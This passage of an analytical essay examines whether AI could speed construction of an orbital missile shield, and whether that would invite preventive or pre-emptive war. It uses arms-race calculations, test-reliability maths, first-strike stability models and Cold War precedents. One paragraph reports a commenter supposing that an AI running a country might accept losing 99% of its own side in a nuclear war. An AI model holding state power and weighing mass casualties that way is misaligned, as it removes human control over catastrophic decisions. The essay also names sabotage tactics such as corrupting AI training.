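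Factories are another source of delay, and China often leads in manufacturing. It produces nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about 17%. In 2024 Chinese factories installed roughly 295,000 industrial robots, more than half the world total, and American factories about 34,000. If robots built more robots and a country's industry doubled every year, a seven-month head start would make the leader's industry 1.5 times as large as it would otherwise have been. China's manufacturing is about 1.7 times the size of America's, so at that rate the United States would need a head start of about nine months to catch up. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

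However, national totals can mislead because an orbital shield relies on unusual industries. China launches far fewer rockets than SpaceX does, and no Chinese company makes satellites on SpaceX's scale. The United States is strongest in the industries needed to build a shield, while China is strong in missiles and construction, which are needed to respond to one. To build a shield itself, China would first have to close a large gap in launch capacity.

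### The race in one calculation

Suppose the United States starts building a shield of 5,000 interceptors, and China responds from the first day by adding missiles near Hami, where all 110 existing silos are full. At today's pace, China needs two years to put its first new missile on duty and then adds 50 a year. That rate is ambitious, since China seems to have been filling its silos at about 17 a year. After six years, China has a booster that burns for only 100 seconds, and every later missile uses it.

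Against a full salvo, the builder falls behind immediately. To fire one interceptor at each of the 50 missiles a rival adds each year, the builder would need about 12,500 more interceptors annually, roughly four times the number of Starlink satellites SpaceX launched in 2025.

The small shield has a better chance. Suppose the United States first destroys 95% of the silos, and the shield then fires two shots at each surviving missile. A shield of 5,000 can stop ten ordinary missiles this way, so it works only if no more than ten survive.

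The table uses the three build-out times of 11, 6 and 3 years. The slowest assumes little help from AI, and the other two are about 1.8 and 3.7 times as fast. Where AI helps both sides, China's delays shrink and its output grows by the same factor. The last column gives the number of interceptors the United States would need on the day it finishes its 5,000.

| Build-out | Whose work AI speeds up | New missiles | Fast-burn missiles among them | Survivors of the strike | Interceptors needed |
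|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | Neither side's | 450 | 250 | 28 | 29,500 |
| 6 years | Both sides' | 450 | 250 | 28 | 29,500 |
| 6 years | The builder's only | 200 | 0 | 16 | 7,700 |
| 3 years | Both sides' | 450 | 250 | 28 | 29,500 |
| 3 years | Both, but China's seven months later | 370 | 170 | 24 | 20,300 |
| 3 years | The builder's only | 50 | 0 | 8 | 4,000 |

When AI speeds up both sides equally, the result is the same as with no AI but comes sooner. In the three-year race, China would have to add about 180 missiles a year, which would be very fast but slower than the American Minuteman build-up of the 1960s. The shield of 5,000 works only in the last row, where the builder takes three years and China gets no help from AI.

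With a three-year build-out, the builder's AI lead would have to last at least 2.7 years, more than four times the seven months Pimpale describes. If China gets the same AI after L years, then by the end of the build-out it has done L + 3.7 × (3 − L) years of work, measured at today's pace. Bringing Hami to 200 missiles, enough for ten to survive the strike, takes 3.8 years of such work. In the six-year race, even a permanent lead would not be enough, because China could finish that work in time without the AI.

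A short delay in building the shield could also reverse the result. If the three-year build-out took ten months longer, China would pass 200 missiles before the shield was ready. A six-month investigation after a failed flight test would use up more than half of that margin.

The outcome also depends on how fast China adds missiles. If it added only 17 a year, as its recent loading suggests, and had no help from AI, the six-year shield would also work, because it would need about 4,400 interceptors. If AI sped up both sides, China would still defeat the shield at the same slow rate, because it would have about 85 fast-burn missiles and the builder would need about 10,000 interceptors.

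China would also gain from AI that could design but could not build. Suppose that in the three-year race AI sped up only work on the new booster, while silo construction stayed at today's pace. China would have 50 new missiles, but all of them would burn for 100 seconds, and the builder would need about 5,900 interceptors instead of 4,000. The AI that the builder needs for its interceptors could also help design boosters, so the builder could hardly count on China lacking such tools unless the builder had a long lead in AI.

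Secrecy could take the place of a lead in AI. If AI helped both sides equally, the builder would have to hide the three-year build-out for almost two years. A rival that missed the flight tests and waited for production interceptors to appear would have about 15 months of warning. Working 3.7 times as fast as today, it could add about 130 missiles in that time, and the builder would again need about 5,900 interceptors. The outcome would then be so close that a difference of a few months on either side could decide it.

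Even in the builder's best case, the advantage would be temporary. If the United States kept making 4,000 interceptors a year, it could stay ahead of China's ordinary missiles, but the need to replace worn-out satellites would limit the constellation to 20,000. China would field its first fast-burn missiles in year six and have enough to overwhelm the shield by year nine, after the shield had worked for about six years.

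The builder could extend that period by doubling its interceptor output every year. Starting from 4,000 interceptors a year, it could match even a full salvo from Hami by about year six, firing one interceptor at each missile, if China kept adding only 50 missiles a year. Keeping that up would take more than 450 full Starship flights in the following year. If China also doubled its missile output every year, the builder would never catch up, because each new missile would still require about 250 more interceptors, or about 1,200 once the new booster was ready.

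## How sure would a leader have to be before relying on the shield?

A builder that won the race would have enough interceptors in orbit, but its leader would still have to decide whether to trust them. Suppose the choice is between leaving things as they are and disarming a rival from behind the shield. If success would bring a gain G and failure a loss L, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is greater than

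L ÷ (L + G).

If losing several cities would be nine times as bad as dominance would be good, the leader would need to be 90% sure. If it would be 100 times as bad, the leader would need to be 99% sure. Most leaders would probably want more than 90%, so that figure is a lenient starting point.

### How many tests would it take?

Suppose the rival launches 100 missiles and the leader wants a 90% chance of stopping them all. If p is the chance of stopping each missile, p¹⁰⁰ must be at least 0.9, so p must be about 0.999. If two interceptors go after each missile, it escapes only when both miss, so each interceptor needs a success rate of about 0.97.

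The builder would also have to show that its interceptors are this good. An interceptor with a success rate of p would pass n tests in a row with probability pⁿ. By the usual 95% standard of confidence, engineers can rule out rates below p once pⁿ falls under 5%. The number of tests they need, all without a failure, is

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln p,

or roughly 3 ÷ (1 − p). The table applies this to a 90% chance of stopping every missile.

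| Missiles launched | Chance of stopping each | Flawless tests to show this directly | Success rate per shot, with two independent shots | Flawless tests to show this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 29 | 0.68 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 285 | 0.90 | 28 |
| 26 | 0.996 | 740 | 0.94 | 46 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 2,844 | 0.97 | 91 |

A single failure in the last case would raise the number of tests from 91 to 145.

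Ninety-one tests is a lot for missile defence, but a rich builder could manage it. At CBO's price of $22 million each, the interceptors would cost about $2 billion, not counting the target missiles. A shield of 5,000 interceptors needs about 1,000 replacements a year, and if the builder used one in 20 of those in tests, it would reach 91 in under two years. The tests would have to include interceptors that had spent years in orbit, and the builder would have to start again whenever it changed the design.

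The builder can run 91 tests instead of 2,844 only by assuming that the two shots are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

### Faults that every interceptor shares

In its discussion of midcourse defence, the American Physical Society's 2025 study points out that extra shots do not help if the interceptors fail because of a common design flaw or because they cannot distinguish the warhead from other objects. An orbital shield could have similar problems. Every interceptor would run much the same software, so if a new Chinese missile accelerated in a way the software was not designed to handle, both shots would probably miss. Jamming could also affect all the interceptors over a missile field at once.

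If c is the chance that such a fault disables the whole shield, the chance of stopping all 100 missiles falls from 0.9 to

(1 − c) × 0.9.

With a 10% chance of a shared fault, the leader's 90% confidence falls to 81%. Firing a third interceptor at each missile would raise it to just under 90%, and further shots could not raise it above 90%.

Testing interceptors one at a time would reveal little about c, because some faults would appear only when the network had to manage a whole salvo. The builder would need 29 full-scale trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance of such a fault was below 10%. Each trial would use 100 target missiles and 200 interceptors. The interceptors alone would cost about $128 billion for all 29 trials. Even then, the rival's missiles might behave differently from the builder's own targets.

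### The midcourse record

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, with its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, is the only American defence against ICBMs with a long test record. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016), the first ten intercept tests, from October 1999 to February 2005, all used prototype or substitute parts instead of production interceptors. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts ‘Salvo Engagement’ GMD Test* counts a March 2019 test as the 19th intercept test and the 11th reported success. It was the first to fire a salvo, 18 years after Congress asked for one. In December 2023 an interceptor hit an intermediate-range target dropped from a cargo aircraft, Janes reported.

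Puresource News reports that the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which supports missile defence, counts 12 hits and 8 misses in 21 tests between 1999 and 2023. Puresource News does not explain the remaining test. Twelve hits in 21 tests is a 57% success rate, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 75%.

In a real attack, the plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor works 57% of the time and failures are independent, four would stop one warhead about 97% of the time. Against ten missiles, with one warhead each and no decoys, firing four at each warhead would use 40 of the 44 interceptors and stop all ten about 71% of the time. If the true success rate were 37%, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 18%.

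These figures combine all the tests, but the system uses three types of kill vehicle with different success rates. To meet a presidential deadline of 2004, the Missile Defense Agency put most of its interceptors in silos before their design had passed an intercept test. It has since made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle. Anyone rushing to build an orbital shield would also be tempted to deploy interceptors before their design had passed a test.

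Critics also doubt that the successful tests show much about how the system would perform in a real attack. John Tierney, a former congressman, called the tests "highly scripted to maximize success" in an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He noted that the crews knew the timing in advance, worked in good conditions, and faced only simple decoys. The Union of Concerned Scientists made the same complaint about decoys in 2019. The May 2017 test was the first to hit an ICBM-class target. Vice Admiral Jim Syring, who then ran the Missile Defense Agency, defended it as a realistic copy of a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*.

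The Missile Defense Agency prefers to count attempts across all its systems. By 2021, 92 of 112 had hit their targets, or 82%. Most were against shorter-range missiles, which are slower and easier to hit, so the count is better evidence that interceptors can destroy missiles by colliding with them than that the homeland system works.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, takes a position between the two sides. Its review for fiscal 2025, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, says the midcourse system has shown that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But DOT&E also found that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new feature rather than to imitate combat, and that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against cyberattack under realistic conditions.

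### Software that nobody can try in full

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative on battle-management software. In a set of short essays explaining his decision, he argued that programmers make large programs reliable by using them and correcting the faults they find. For a missile shield, they could not write an exact specification, because they would not know how Soviet weapons and decoys would behave. They also could not test the software under realistic conditions before a war, and the war would be over before they could correct anything.

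The rest of the panel agreed that the early, centralised designs were unworkable but thought a looser network could succeed. If groups of weapons worked almost independently, engineers could test one group and infer how the whole network would perform. Brilliant Pebbles later took this idea further. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories compared the task to building the American telephone network, which was huge, spread out and reliable. Parnas's supporters replied that telephone engineers could watch their network under real loads every day, and that nobody was attacking it.

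In January 1990 AT&T's long-distance network failed for nine hours. Its 114 switching centres worked independently, but they all ran the same faulty software, and each one that restarted sent messages that made its neighbours restart too. Engineers had tested the software before installing it without finding the fault. They fixed it within the day, which the crews of a missile shield could not do. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1988 that a shield might well fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war.

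AI would help with parts of this problem, since it could write and check code far faster than people and simulate millions of attacks to find faults. Engineers can also sometimes prove mathematically that a program will never break a stated rule. The Republic of Agora (2025) reports that such proofs are becoming possible for certain kinds of AI, and argues that nuclear command systems need them because good average performance isn't enough. But a proof covers only the conditions that engineers have written down, so Parnas's point about the specification still holds.

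Recent wars support his point about use. American crews have used regional defences against Iranian and Houthi missiles, and DOT&E reports that analysing these battles has improved software and tactics. An orbital shield against nuclear missiles would get no such practice.

### Why destroying 95% might not be enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani start from the damage that a few surviving weapons could do. If 5% survived, that would be 31 of China's 620 warheads and 90 of the roughly 1,800 that Russia deploys. The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. The 5% figure comes from the summary by 80,000 Hours, and Winter-Levy uses 10% as his example in the conversation, but the argument is the same at either figure.

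They say an attacker would need to know the position of every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at the same moment, and be sure it had seen through every decoy. It could not practise on the real targets. Even a cyberattack on a rival's command network would be hard to rehearse, because a trial run might look like the start of a war, and a model of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of its closely guarded details. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. She doubts the president would believe this, or act on it if he did.

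A more intelligent system would not remove this doubt, because the rival holds the missing information. A rival could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the defender's AI training data. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

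The summary's standard of 100% certainty is too strict, though. Leaders never have it, and some have started wars on much worse odds. The argument holds if L, the loss from failure, is very large compared with G. That is a judgement about what leaders value, and people who disagree with Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly dispute either that judgement or how much uncertainty engineers could remove.

### Could a leader settle for less?

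Better simulation could remove some of the uncertainty. The United States has assessed its nuclear warheads without exploding any since 1992, but its models draw on more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Missile defence has much less data, and the Missile Defense Agency does not yet fully use what it has. In fiscal 2024 it stopped funding a simulation of the whole defence that DOT&E considers essential for a full assessment. AI could probably build such a model quickly and fit it to data from every test flight. The model would be good at finding software faults that appear only under heavy load, but it could not predict a decoy that the rival had kept secret.

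A shield would not need to be as reliable if it only had to stop the 26 Russian missiles left by a 95% effective disarming strike. As the table shows, each interceptor would need a success rate of 0.94 instead of 0.97, and the builder would need 46 flawless tests instead of 91. But the leader would then depend on the strike as well. If there were a 10% chance that Russia would launch on warning, the overall chance of success would fall to about 81%, because the shield could not stop several hundred missiles. The builder can test interceptors against its own targets, but it cannot test the strike.

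Some leaders might not insist on stopping every missile. Winter-Levy contrasts "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, with the view that any large retaliation makes victory meaningless. Supporters of damage limitation see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and by that standard a mediocre shield is worth having. If each interceptor worked only 70% of the time and the shield fired two at each of the 26 missiles, two or three would get through, and the builder could demonstrate that success rate with nine flawless tests. But a leader who wants to limit the damage from a war that is already coming may not be willing to start one. Damage limitation also makes threats more believable, and a leader might rely on the shield for that without ever ordering a strike.

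An authoritarian leader might accept more risk. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay's author agrees that an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms about sacrifices for long-term security. The author adds that once machines do all the work, any state would depend less on its civilians and might care less about protecting them.

Another commenter goes further, arguing that an AI system that ran a country could spread its computers widely and restore destroyed copies from backups, so it might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. L in the formula would then be much smaller. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that the AI, and not a human government, makes the decision. The AI would also need power stations and chip factories after the war, and chip factories are few, large and easy to hit, so it would have more to lose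 than the commenter suggests.

### What the rival has to assume

Uncertainty about the shield would affect its owner and a rival differently. Suppose both know only that each interceptor works somewhere between 50% and 95% of the time, and that the shield would fire two at each of 26 surviving missiles. At 50%, six or seven missiles would get through. At 95%, there is a 94% chance that none would. A cautious owner would plan for the first case and not attack, while a cautious rival would plan for the second and build more missiles. The American Physical Society notes that even an imperfect defence affects the arms race immediately.

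Britain, for example, responded to the Soviet missile defences around Moscow without waiting for proof that they worked. The Soviet Union deployed 64 interceptors there, far too few to stop an American attack, but Britain had only a few submarines and worried that the system might stop their missiles. In the 1970s it secretly developed Chevaline, a new front end for its Polaris missiles with decoys and harder warheads, at a cost of about £1 billion.

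Official statements can have a similar effect. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from the law describing the attacks that American missile defences should stop. The change gave Russian and Chinese planners a new reason to prepare for more interceptors, although the United States still had only a few dozen.

The owner might still benefit if the rival feared its own missiles would fail and backed down in a crisis, as supporters of damage limitation hope. But the owner could not count on this, because it would not know how much the rival believed in the shield, and a rival that had already added missiles and decoys would have less reason to back down.

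### The American monopoly, 1945–49

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could not strike American cities. Winter-Levy uses this period to argue that leaders may not exploit an advantage. He says American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or the blame for starting one.

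The atomic monopoly also gave the United States less bargaining power than one might expect. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman supplied the city by air instead of forcing the roads open. He moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after the airlift succeeded. The bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport aircraft, but it did not prevent the blockade. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union put enormous effort into its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

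Practical limits explain some of this restraint. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and its propeller-driven bombers could not have disabled the Soviet Union quickly with them. A military committee concluded in May 1949 that even the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself bring surrender. The Red Army could also have overrun western Europe in reply. The advantage was therefore much smaller than a working shield and a successful disarming strike would bring, so the case is weaker evidence of how a leader would behave with that much power. It is better evidence that leaders consider harms other than retaliation against their own cities.

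The American government also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, so officials believed they had years to decide. The owner of an orbital shield might expect a much shorter advantage, because it could watch its rival test faster missiles.

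## Would the build-out give either side a reason to strike first?

A state that expects a rival's shield to work has a reason to attack before the rival finishes it, and the shield's owner has a reason to strike before faster missiles make it obsolete. Strategists call such periods windows of vulnerability, a phrase American analysts popularised in the late 1970s, when they feared that accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American silos. No attack came, and in 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft played down the danger, partly because American submarines and bombers would have survived.

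A build-out could encourage both preventive and pre-emptive strikes. A state strikes preventively because it expects the balance to worsen, and pre-emptively to get ahead of an attack that seems imminent.

### Why a promise might not be enough

War destroys part of what two states are fighting over, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains that they might fight anyway, even if each knew everything about the other, because nothing can hold a rising state to promises it makes before a rapid shift in power.

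Suppose a builder and a rival are dividing something worth 1, and each would have a 50% chance of winning a war today. War would destroy 20% of the prize, so each could expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from fighting, compared with 0.50 from an even split. But the builder's shield will soon raise its chance of winning to 90%. It could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving the rival at most 0.28. The builder can promise today to respect the even split, but later it will have no reason to do so. The rival therefore does better by fighting now, for an expected 0.40, than by waiting for at most 0.28.

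If the shield raises the builder's chance of winning by Δ, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, a patient rival prefers to fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.20. War is worthwhile for the rival only if it would destroy less than about 29% of the prize. Even if the shield guaranteed victory, which would raise Δ to 0.5, that threshold would be a third. An all-out nuclear war between two intact arsenals would destroy far more than that, so in this model a lagging state has no reason to start one over a shield.

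A limited attack on satellites is more likely to pass the test. Suppose it would usually destroy 5% of the prize but might escalate into a nuclear war that destroyed 90%. With Δ at 0.4, the rival would accept up to a 28% chance of escalation. If it thought the shield had only a 50% chance of working, Δ would fall to 0.2 and it would accept only about a 14% chance, so doubts about the shield make the rival more cautious as well as the owner.

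These figures favor the attacker because they assume that an attack would settle the dispute permanently, but a builder that lost its first satellites could launch more. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection, that the theory explains why a war might begin better than it explains how fighting would solve the underlying problem. The model also weighs losses in proportion to their size. A leader who found losing even one city intolerable would be less willing to attack than the formula implies, and one who feared losing the whole country to a dominant rival might be more willing.

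Powell shows that an advantage in striking first works in the same way, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If each side would win 75% of the time by attacking first and 25% of the time after being attacked, the difference of 0.5 takes the place of Δ. The shield meant only for missiles that survive a first strike creates this kind of advantage, because it is nearly useless unless its owner strikes first.

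He also describes a slower route to war, in which deterring an enemy forever costs more than eliminating the threat is expected to cost. Replacing a fifth of a 5,000-satellite shield every year would cost about $22 billion at the Congressional Budget Office's price. That is a lot of money, but saving it seems a weak reason to risk nuclear war.

### What each side might do

The table lists the main options in rough order of escalation. The order is a judgement, and a cyberattack that reached a nuclear command network could be more dangerous than destroying a satellite.

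| Action | Likely actor | What it could achieve | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to launch on warning | Rival | Defeats a shield sized for surviving missiles | A false alarm could start a war |
| Spying and covert cyber sabotage | Either | Months of delay | The victim may see preparations for an attack |
| Jamming or dazzling satellites | Rival | Disrupts tests and sensors | Looks like the opening of a missile attack |
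| Destroying interceptors in orbit | Rival | Stops deployment while the constellation is small | An open attack, though it need not kill anyone |
| Conventional strikes on launch sites, factories or data centres | Rival | A year or more of delay | Deaths on the builder's soil |
| Conventional strikes on new silos or missile factories | Builder | Keeps the rival's force small enough to stop | Looks like the start of a disarming strike |
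| Nuclear burst in orbit | Rival | Wears down the whole constellation | Harms every country's satellites |
| Disarming nuclear strike | Builder | Removes the rival's deterrent, if it works | Retaliation against the builder's cities |

The rival could defeat the shield just by delaying the build-out. In the three-year race worked out above, in which only the builder has fast AI, a ten-month delay gave China enough time to reach 200 missiles at Hami and defeat the shield. Sabotage might cause such a delay without a war. Launch sites are an obvious target because there are so few of them. After a Falcon 9 exploded on its Florida pad in September 2016, SpaceX did not launch from that pad again until December 2017. Destroying data centres would help the rival most at the start, while AI systems were designing the interceptors, and much less once production satellites were flying.

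The builder would be tempted to strike later. Even in its best case, the small shield worked for only about six years before China had enough fast-burn missiles to overwhelm it. A leader who had paid for the shield might see those years as the only chance to use it. Attacking new silos or missile factories would prolong the advantage, but the rival could not easily tell such a raid from the start of an attack on its whole arsenal.

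Launch on warning is the least visible response, and probably the fastest. It destroys no satellites, and outsiders might not notice the change. A shield sized to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike would instead face a full salvo. The rival needs early-warning satellites and radars, practised crews and a change in its orders, and China already has much of this.

Launch on warning carries a standing risk of accidental war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real attack to be larger. Under launch on warning, a crew would have only minutes to make such a judgement, and a small shield would push the rival to decide even faster. Golden Dome might also lead adversaries to automate their retaliation, a possibility raised in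 an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for passing on launch authority if a strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

A builder that knew its rival would launch on warning might try to blind the rival's warning satellites before striking, so the rival would have to treat any sudden loss of one as a possible attack.

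### Do partial defences reward striking first?

Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that works for the American military, studied this problem while Reagan's programme was under way. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), Glenn Kent and his colleagues set out a way to measure how strongly each side's forces tempt it to attack. In simplified form, a side's cost C is the share of its own country that it loses, plus a weight λ times the share of the enemy's country left undamaged. Dividing the cost of going first by the cost of going second gives one side's incentive, and multiplying the two sides' ratios gives an index:

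(C first ÷ C second) for one side × (C first ÷ C second) for the other.

An index near one means neither gains much by hurrying, while an index near zero means that at least one does.

A hypothetical case shows how a partial shield changes the incentive to strike first. Each side has 600 warheads. A side that strikes first fires 300 at the enemy's missiles, leaving the enemy 150 to retaliate with, and keeps 300 for cities. Every 50 warheads that arrive destroy half of what remains. Only the builder has a shield, and the table gives the damage to the builder.

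| Warheads the shield can stop | Damage if the builder strikes first | Damage if the rival strikes first | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 98% | 11 points |
| 50 | 75% | 97% | 22 points |
| 100 | 50% | 94% | 44 points |
| 150 | 0% | 88% | 88 points |
| 200 | 0% | 75% | 75 points |
| 250 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | None |

With no shield, the builder faces ruin whether or not it strikes first. It gains most from striking first when its shield can stop retaliation weakened by that strike but not a full attack. The gain disappears once the shield can stop a full attack too. If λ is 0.3, the index falls from 0.74 with no shield to below 0.01 with one that stops 150 warheads.

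The rival also has more reason to strike first. If it waits and the builder strikes, its 150 surviving warheads do no damage, whereas if it fires first, half of its 300 city-bound warheads get through. A leader who believed war was coming would have a strong reason to fire early, although doing so would not save the rival's own country.

In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) applied the method to American and Soviet forces. They judged the existing balance robust, but found that a nationwide defence deployed by either superpower in competition with the other's missiles would generally weaken it. They thought some level of defence might handle accidental or unauthorised launches and attacks by third countries without weakening the balance, but Phase I of Reagan's programme seemed to exceed that level. They also considered effective bombers on both sides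 critical to any move towards defence, because bombers would preserve some ability to retaliate as missiles became less able to do so.

Four years earlier, in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) were more hopeful that, in favourable conditions, the United States could reach a strong defence without passing through a dangerous period. They warned that this was less likely if the defences were themselves vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy silos without better protecting their own forces. The shield discussed here does badly on both counts, because its orbital interceptors are exposed to anti-satellite weapons and it depends on a strike against silos. In *Strategic Defenses and Crisis Stability*, a RAND study, Wilkening, Watman and Kennedy (1989) also examined how defences affect a crisis, which had become a central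 issue in the debate.

These models describe two superpowers and depend on guesses about what leaders value, but their useful result, the shape of the curve, does not depend on the exact numbers. A limited defence may do little harm, and a nearly perfect one removes its owner's need to strike first, but a country building from one to the other must pass through the most dangerous stage.

Supporters of missile defence say the greater danger is leaving the country undefended. NIPP (2025), the National Institute for Public Policy, describes the traditional American case for remaining vulnerable to Russia and China, which rests on fears of arms racing and of pressure to strike first in a crisis. *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters, 2026), from the Heritage Foundation, rejects that case. Peters argues that an enemy might believe a limited attack would deter an undefended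 United States from responding, and that any two of the three main nuclear powers could together gain first-strike superiority over the third. This is a good argument for a defence that stops small attacks, but a weaker one for a shield large enough to intercept another state's retaliation, because that state would then be exposed in the way Peters wants the United States to escape.

### Why earlier windows did not lead to war

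Americans discussed preventive war openly in the early years of the Cold War. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could rise further, though historians dispute whether he meant more than a threat. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. About a week later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

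President Eisenhower privately wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war before Soviet weapons became overwhelming. His government's security policy rejected preventive war by the end of 1954. Officials were right about the shift in power, as the Soviet Union later gained the ability to destroy American cities. They held back because war, as during the American nuclear monopoly, would have been ruinous even with an American lead, and because many of them thought an unprovoked attack was wrong.

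The Kennedy and Johnson administrations then considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack, which in Powell's terms means that Δ was expected to be small. In September, Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack and preferred to let China's first test go ahead. China exploded the bomb on 16 October.

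The Strategic Defense Initiative is the closest precedent, and the Soviet Union never attacked it. Soviet leaders campaigned against it, and at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if it was confined to laboratories. By 1987 he had dropped that condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles. Soviet scientists had identified cheap countermeasures, and the programme had no interceptors in orbit to attack. Any shift in power was distant and uncertain, and diplomacy and countermeasures were better responses than war.

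All three cases fit the theory, but they are weak tests of it because none combined a large, rapid and probable shift in power with a low-risk way to stop it. States have acted when the risk was lower. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked could reply with nuclear weapons, as a shield's builder could. That difference probably makes open attacks on the builder's territory unlikely and covert sabotage much more plausible. The likelihood of an attack on unmanned satellites falls somewhere between the two, and there is no precedent for one between nuclear powers.

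### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of Scale AI) propose a theory of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They argue that no state would seek unchallenged dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. The dangers they list include a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back.

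Their escalation ladder begins with espionage and covert interference, such as blackmailing insiders or corrupting the training of an AI model. The next rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missile strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities. They expect the lower rungs to be enough. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to make the ladder clear in advance, put data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and refrain from fortifying the sites. They compare this last restraint with the 1972 ABM Treaty, under which both superpowers chose to remain vulnerable.

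Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect disempowerment, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. He thinks China might hesitate because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up anyway. There is also no obvious moment to act, since a leader could expand its computing in steps too small to justify an attack. According to the Modern War Institute's article, neither side is likely to know when the other has crossed a decisive threshold in AI.

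A shield would give rivals clearer warning than an AI model does, because interceptor tests and thousands of launches are hard to miss. A rival could also state in advance which tests or launches it would not tolerate. This would make the threat of sabotage a more credible deterrent to a shield than to AI research. But factories, launch pads and satellites are harder to disable discreetly than software, and the rival would have to keep damaging them as the builder made repairs. Sabotage also gives the builder a reason to fortify its sites and hide its work, and rivals would then lose information that keeps them calm.

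*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, in Political Violence at a Glance, introduces work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. A rival that can see the investment can deter it by threatening war, and peace holds. If the investment might be secret, the rival may attack on suspicion alone. In their example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no nuclear programme.

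### Ways to close the window

Suppose the builder announced a slower deployment that raised its chance of winning by five percentage points a year for eight years, instead of 40 points at once. The rival would then lose about 0.04 of the prize by waiting another year, far less than the 0.20 that war would destroy, so Powell's model predicts peace. The rival would still end up with only 0.28 of the prize unless it used the time to respond. A slow build-out would usually give it enough time to do so, which is the more important benefit.

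A shield's usefulness may not grow steadily, however. A shield that stops four of five surviving missiles still leaves a city exposed, so most of its value could come from the last few launches. In the version of Powell's model where control of some territory changes the balance suddenly, a jump of at least d ÷ (1 − d), or 25 points in the example, leads to war. Openness does not guarantee peace either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of Hitler's aims.

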